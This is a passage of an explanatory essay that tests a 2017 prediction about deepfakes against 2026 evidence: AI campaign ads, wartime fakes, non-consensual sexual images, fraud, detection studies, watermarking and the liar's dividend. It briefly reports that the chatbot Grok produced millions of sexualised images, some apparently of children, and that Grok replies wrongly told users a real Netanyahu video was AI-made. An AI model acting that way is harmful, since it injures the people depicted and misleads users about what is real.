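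These figures include harmless ads with AI-made visuals as well as deepfakes. They are also too low, because the project misses some AI ads. Michael Franz, one of its directors, explained in Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* that his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as one of Barack Obama patting a Republican candidate on the back, but misses subtler uses of AI. Although $187 million is a sharp rise, the known AI ads accounted for less than 3% of all ad spending for the cycle, which Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put above $7 billion by late October.

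Some of the ads were the kind of fake Bilton had warned about. One, which eNCA's *AI ad blitz distorts US midterms* (2026) described as looking "hyper-real", showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11". In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads mocking the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico, including one in which a lifelike Talarico calls Jesus "a radical feminist". PolitiFact found that the ads were shown about 1.4 million times on Facebook. They reached fewer people than that, in a state with more than 18 million registered voters. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, later released his own realistic AI video of Talarico.

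Bilton did not foresee how these fakes would reach people. He thought a forger would only have to post a shocking clip and the public would spread it. In 2026 political groups paid to reach viewers, and the $187 million went to showing the ads, since making them cost very little. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI makes false content cheap to produce but not to distribute. It also weakens the demand argument, because a viewer doesn't have to seek out an ad that interrupts a football match.

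Paid ads also don't fit the idea of a race between a fake and its correction well, because reporters identified many of these videos while they were still running. Some carried labels, but over 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Research suggests that labels don't stop false ads from persuading voters, The Express Tribune reported. This is the strongest midterm evidence for Bilton's view that rebuttal makes little difference.

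It is much less clear whether the ads changed votes. The Washington Times (2026) wrote that an AI ad against the Kentucky congressman Thomas Massie "in part, did its job", because he lost his seat. But more was spent on advertising in his race than in any previous House race, and no evidence separates the AI ad's effect from that of everything else voters saw.

Fake video and audio may also damage trust in general. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a Marist University survey from March in which 85% of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. Election officials worry that such content will undermine confidence in the voting system, according to *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026), which reports from a meeting of researchers held days before the vote. Persily, whose account of the 2016 campaign appeared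 a few months after Bilton's essay, told Axios (*Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, 2026) that as people see more artificial media, they may become less able to tell true from false, and may care less. These are expectations and fears, and any loss of trust caused by AI video would be hard to separate from a decline that began long before it.

Written fake news also became easier to get published. In October OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false articles under their names for small and medium-sized outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). A legitimate outlet already has an audience, so the forger doesn't need to find one. This seems a more serious problem for the demand argument than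 another thousand posts on an obscure website.

### The war on Iran

The war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026 tested the claim in different conditions. People far from a war want to see what is happening, but there is often little real footage in the first hours. A fake can meet this demand for any pictures at all before a genuine recording exists.

Even so, people still used older methods, such as mislabelling real footage. In *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026), the British fact-checkers at Full Fact examined a video that supposedly showed American strikes on Iran but mixed fake content with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza.

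Governments posted AI videos too, often without pretending they were real. In *Behind gunfire and bloodshed* (2026), the Chinese state-owned newspaper Global Times criticised the White House for combining footage of airstrikes with popular video effects. Such clips are propaganda but not fake news. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) was more concerned with the doubt AI casts on real events, such as the strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the war.

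One wartime fake illustrates how little a correction can achieve. In April the fact-checking site Lead Stories found that a TikTok video of American soldiers kneeling in prayer on a runway was AI-made. The correction had been public for seven months when Trump posted the video on 15 November, according to *Trump drops ‘absolutely sickening’ AI troop video* (Willis, 2026). On the same day 60 Minutes, now Bilton's programme, had revealed that Iran had hit at least 31 American military and diplomatic sites.

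### Sexual images and fraud

On Radiolab, and in the passages of the essay that other sites reproduced, Bilton worried about news and politics, but the clearest harm from deepfakes has come from pornography made without the subject's consent. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornography of this kind, nearly all of it showing women. The tools have since become much easier to use. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around the start of 2026, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

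Telling people that a nude image is fake does little to help the person it depicts. A schoolgirl whose classmates share a fake nude of her suffers even if they all know it is fake. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but a whole school could still see one in that time.

Fraud does depend on belief, but a scam has to fool only one person, and only briefly. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent about $25 million to criminals after a video call in which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all deepfakes. The employee had only until the end of the call to spot the deception, while voters have weeks to hear the other side of a political claim. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish scams from political misinformation partly because a more sophisticated video could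 make a scam more convincing. The FBI recorded more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. That total covers every kind of AI-assisted fraud, so cloned voices and faces account for only part of it.

### Was Bilton right about spread?

Bilton was right that false stories move fast and that corrections often fail to stop them. He was wrong to assume that a fake has "done its job" once people have seen it. No deepfake is known to have decided a national election. Of the two best-known last-minute attempts, one failed and the other's effect cannot be proved. Evidence from the midterms could still change this conclusion, because researchers have had only a month to study them and a few hundred votes can decide a local race. So far, AI has made political falsehoods more common and more vivid, but there is no good evidence that they persuade more people than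 the slowed video of Pelosi did.

Bilton's claim holds up much better for private victims. He imagined a forger who needed a president's voice and millions of viewers, but a fraudster has to fool only one employee. A fake nude does its harm once it reaches a single classroom, before anyone thinks of issuing a correction.

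## Can people tell what is real, and can real recordings be denied?

Bilton expected that nobody would be able to tell fake recordings from real ones. Taken literally, that means people would be right only half the time, the same as a coin toss. Researchers have tested this with voices, faces and video, and people usually do modestly better than that.

### Voices, faces and video

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs, the service used to make the fake Biden call. They played single clips, half of them clones, to 300 listeners and asked whether each was real. The listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones as fake and 67% of the real clips as real. Most clips lasted a few seconds, and people did better with longer ones.

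Another 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices were artificial. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same person, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time, although they rarely confused two real people with similar voices. This test is closer to a phone scam, because a mother whose son calls to say he is in trouble may wonder whether it is really him but is unlikely to suspect a computer.

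People do even worse with photographs of faces. In a 2022 study by Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid, 315 people told real faces from AI-made ones with 48% accuracy, and a second group reached only 59% after training.

Videos from recent AI generators are about as hard to detect as cloned voices. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 silent clips of everyday scenes each. Half the clips were made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly.

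Some kinds of fake are much harder to spot than others. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025) showed 87 people 36 silent clips, half of them real. Participants spotted 79% of the fakes that software had animated from a still picture, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description, which is worse than chance. The 43% figure is based on only six clips, so one or two unusually good ones could account for it.

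Scores were somewhat higher in two other studies. Participants averaged 66% in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), which also tracked their eyes. People who missed a fault had spent more time looking elsewhere in the picture. In *FakeParts* (2025), 80 people averaged 75%, partly because some clips had obvious changes of style. They had more trouble with subtle edits to part of a real video.

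Viewers may be better at spotting fakes of the famous politicians Bilton had in mind, because they know how those people talk and what they are likely to say. Barrington and colleagues cite a large study in which people identified fabricated political speeches with at least 80% accuracy. The study's fakes predate today's generators, so the figure is probably too high for 2026.

Bilton therefore overstated the realism claim, but not by much. Someone who is right five times in eight can't rely on their own eyes to judge a particular clip. Participants in the experiments know that some clips are fake and look for faults, which people scrolling through their phones seldom do. But they usually lack clues that people have in ordinary life, such as the sound, who posted the clip and whether anyone else has reported the event.

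People have a fair idea of how bad they are at telling real clips from fake ones, though most think others are worse. Before they started, Xue and colleagues' participants predicted on average that they would get 62% right, which was almost exactly correct. They also placed themselves on average at the 63rd percentile of Americans, when the true average must be near the 50th. Those who were too certain about individual clips were more willing to share them and more likely to think a human had made them.

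### How experts look for fakes

Farid told Radiolab in 2017 that anyone who manipulates a file leaves something behind in the data. A camera discards some detail when it saves a photograph as a JPEG, for instance by reducing the number of greens in a lawn, and different cameras do this differently. Farid could therefore check whether a picture that supposedly came straight from an iPhone had an iPhone's pattern of compression. It would not if someone had saved it again in Photoshop. But uploading a picture to Facebook also changes the pattern, so a mismatch doesn't prove tampering.

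Farid said he could probably catch 75% of the fakes made by the 100 best counterfeiters. He needed half a day or a day for each image, but news organisations sometimes gave him 20 minutes. He thought making a fake would always be easier than detecting one.

Farid also looks for mistakes in the scene. In September 2025 a video showed somebody throwing things out of an upstairs window at the White House, and Trump said it was made with AI. Farid told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday (2025), that the shadows were physically consistent, including the falling bag's, and that the flags moved as real flags do. These are good reasons to think the video is real, but they will become weaker as generators get better at rendering shadows and flags.

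Automated detectors are faster but have not solved the problem. The 80 people in *FakeParts* did better than every detector the researchers tested. Developers train detectors on existing fakes, and a new generator may not leave the same traces. In August 2026 Indicator, a publication about online deception, looked for detectors from 13 AI companies. It found six and fooled five of them.

### Watermarks, provenance data and labels

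A company can mark AI content as its software produces it, rather than searching for traces afterwards. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) calls this the active approach. Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman suggested on Radiolab that authentic video could carry a code instead, and people could disbelieve any video without one.

Companies now use both provenance records and watermarks. Content Credentials, the main standard for provenance data, attach a signed record of where a file came from and how it was edited. The record includes a checksum, a number calculated from the file's contents, which no longer matches if somebody alters them. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a hidden pattern in the image or sound itself, so it can survive when the attached record is lost. OpenAI has adopted both for its images and in May 2026 previewed a public tool that checks for them.

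When the marks survive, they can answer a question that would have taken Farid half a day to settle. In October Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Officer Helping Mother Bear Free Her Stuck Cub* (2026) used OpenAI's tool to find a SynthID watermark in a popular video of a roadside rescue. A negative result is much less conclusive. OpenAI warns that its check covers only its own products and that editing, converting or sharing a file can remove the provenance data. A video would pass if it came from another company's generator, or from a model that someone had downloaded and altered to leave no mark.

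In *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), Young and colleagues at Microsoft studied how well these methods work together and with fingerprints, which match a file against a database of known content. According to The Decoder, only 20 of the 60 combinations they modelled gave a high-confidence answer. The team also considered how someone could make real content look synthetic. A politician could then point to a false mark on a real recording as proof that it was fake.

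Social media platforms often ignore the marks that do exist. Indicator published 516 AI-made posts on five platforms in October 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. It reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Results also depended on which AI generator was used. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube identified everything from OpenAI, but LinkedIn and YouTube missed some Meta AI images that Instagram recognised.

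Governments have begun to require labels on AI-made media. China has required both visible labels and hidden ones in the file's data since September 2025. The European Union's AI Act has required disclosure of deepfakes since August 2026, but it exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. California's law requires large AI companies to mark their output and offer a free detection tool, and a 2025 amendment extends it to big platforms from January 2027. These laws will make honest companies' output easier to recognise, but they do little about anonymous forgers. They may also make unlabelled fakes more believable if people start to assume that anything artificial carries a label.

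### Denying real recordings

In a 2019 article in the California Law Review, law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the name "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when real recordings become easier to deny. They argued that a sceptical public would be "primed to doubt the authenticity of real audio and video evidence", as the Associated Press (2025) recalled in *Fake news? Blame it on the bot*. Bilton had made the same point two years earlier, using the Access Hollywood tape as his example. Chesney and Citron added that the dividend grows as the public learns about deepfakes, which means that warnings like Bilton's help create it.

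Trump was already casting doubt on the tape when Bilton's essay appeared in January 2017. The New York Times reported in November 2017 that he had begun suggesting to allies, while still president-elect, that the voice might not be his. WHYY's *Now Trump thinks that his voice is not his voice* quotes the Times' account of a conversation that January in which Trump told a Republican senator he wanted to investigate the recording. VoCo was still in Adobe's laboratory, so he was questioning the tape before the technology was available.

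The attempt failed. Rick Klein (2017) noted in *In questioning authenticity of 'Access Hollywood' tape*, an analysis for ABC News, that Trump had said in a 2016 video statement, "I said it, I was wrong, and I apologize". Billy Bush, the presenter heard laughing on the recording, wrote in reply to the reports, "Of course he said it" (WGBH, 2017). The White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, wouldn't defend the new story in public and told reporters that the president's position had not changed (WTVR, 2017). A witness and Trump's own confession supported the recording, whereas Bilton had said that there would be only the video to set against Trump's word.

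By 2025 Trump was making such denials openly. He called the White House window video "probably AI", although his press team had already told several news outlets that it showed a contractor doing maintenance. He then told reporters, "If something happens that's really bad, maybe I'll have to just blame AI." In 2023 he had also accused the Lincoln Project, an anti-Trump campaign group, of using AI to make him look bad in an advertisement, which the group denied.

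Officials elsewhere have used the same tactic. On the day of Trump's remarks, Venezuela's communications minister, Freddy Ñáñez, called a video of an American strike on a boat in the Caribbean "very likely" AI-made, the Associated Press reported. The Trump administration had published the video and said that the strike killed 11 people. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated images of the violence. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that he did not say which images he meant. Some may well have been fake, but his claim was too vague to check, and it cast doubt on all the real footage too.

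The public sometimes disbelieves a recording that nobody in it has denied. On 12 March 2026 Benjamin Netanyahu gave his first press briefing since the attack on Iran, and people online claimed that he was dead and that the video was AI-made because he seemed to have six fingers. PolitiFact found that he did not have six fingers, and the Indian fact-checkers at BOOM said the extra one was the bulge of his palm. But replies to users from X's chatbot, Grok, described the footage as AI-generated and cited the six fingers as evidence. Netanyahu then posted a video to prove that he was alive. Extra fingers were a well-known fault of early AI images, so looking for them was sensible advice, but in this case it led people to reject a real video.

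### Do false denials work?

The largest test suggests that false denials work much better against a written story than against a video. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive or embarrassing. Some then read a false denial attributed to the politician, claiming either that nobody can tell what is true any more or that opponents were behind the story. Others saw no response.

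Among people who had read about the scandal, both kinds of denial, blaming opponents and appealing to general uncertainty, raised support for the politician by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Neither denial helped when people had watched the scandal on video. When the researchers repeated the video experiment in November 2022, blaming opponents raised support a little, but appealing to general uncertainty still had no effect. People's trust in the media hardly changed. In another of the team's experiments, a fact-check could cancel the gains in support.

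This is good evidence against Bilton's version of the denial claim, because he was thinking of a recording. But the last video test took place before the public could generate realistic video from a sentence, so denials may be more believable now.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, got a different result from an experiment in early 2024. They showed a mostly student German sample of 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, along with an allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read an apology from the politician, and half read a false claim that the video was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they claimed the video was fake, and about 3 when they apologised. People who read the deepfake claim were also more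 likely to think the video had been manipulated.

The dividend is probably smaller than the comparison with an apology suggests. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, which would lower anyone's rating, and the experiment had no group that heard nothing from the politician. In Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis, people's doubts about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in ratings. The footage was also easy to doubt, because viewers didn't know the politicians and the slowed video of Nancy Pelosi had already shown how easily an editor can make a sober person sound drunk.

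### Better judgement or more disbelief?

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman guessed that people would grow more sceptical, and she meant this as reassurance. It is reassuring only if sceptical people get better at telling fakes from real recordings, rather than rejecting more of both.

In the most direct test, reported in 2022, John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow found that warning people about deepfakes made them more likely to think real political videos were fake, but no better at spotting fakes. Knowing more about AI may not help either. In Xue and colleagues' study, people who used AI more, or rated themselves as better at recognising its output, were more overconfident.

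Suspecting all footage does harm because most of it is still real. Suppose one video in 20 is fake and a viewer judges both real and fake videos with 62.5% accuracy, the rate in that study. Out of 1,000 videos, the viewer would correctly reject 31 of the 50 fakes but would also reject about 356 real ones. More than nine in ten of the rejected videos would be real.

There is little sign so far that people have stopped believing video altogether. Xue and colleagues found that their participants had almost no bias towards answering "real" or "AI". They cite earlier work in which people tended to accept AI content as real, so scepticism may have grown, though the studies used different clips. Sarfraz and colleagues report a bias towards calling footage synthetic, but their figures support this only for nature scenes, where participants took slightly more than half of the real clips for AI. Across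 all 36 clips, participants answered "real" a little more often than "AI".

Kemelmacher-Shlizerman was probably right that scepticism would grow, but it has not provided the protection she hoped for. Bilton correctly predicted that people caught on tape would blame the technology, but he assumed too quickly that the excuse would work. When a famous person denies a recording, witnesses, other footage and sometimes the person's own press office can usually contradict the denial. A single phone recording of a crime in a war zone may have no such support, so a government's denial could be enough to discredit it.
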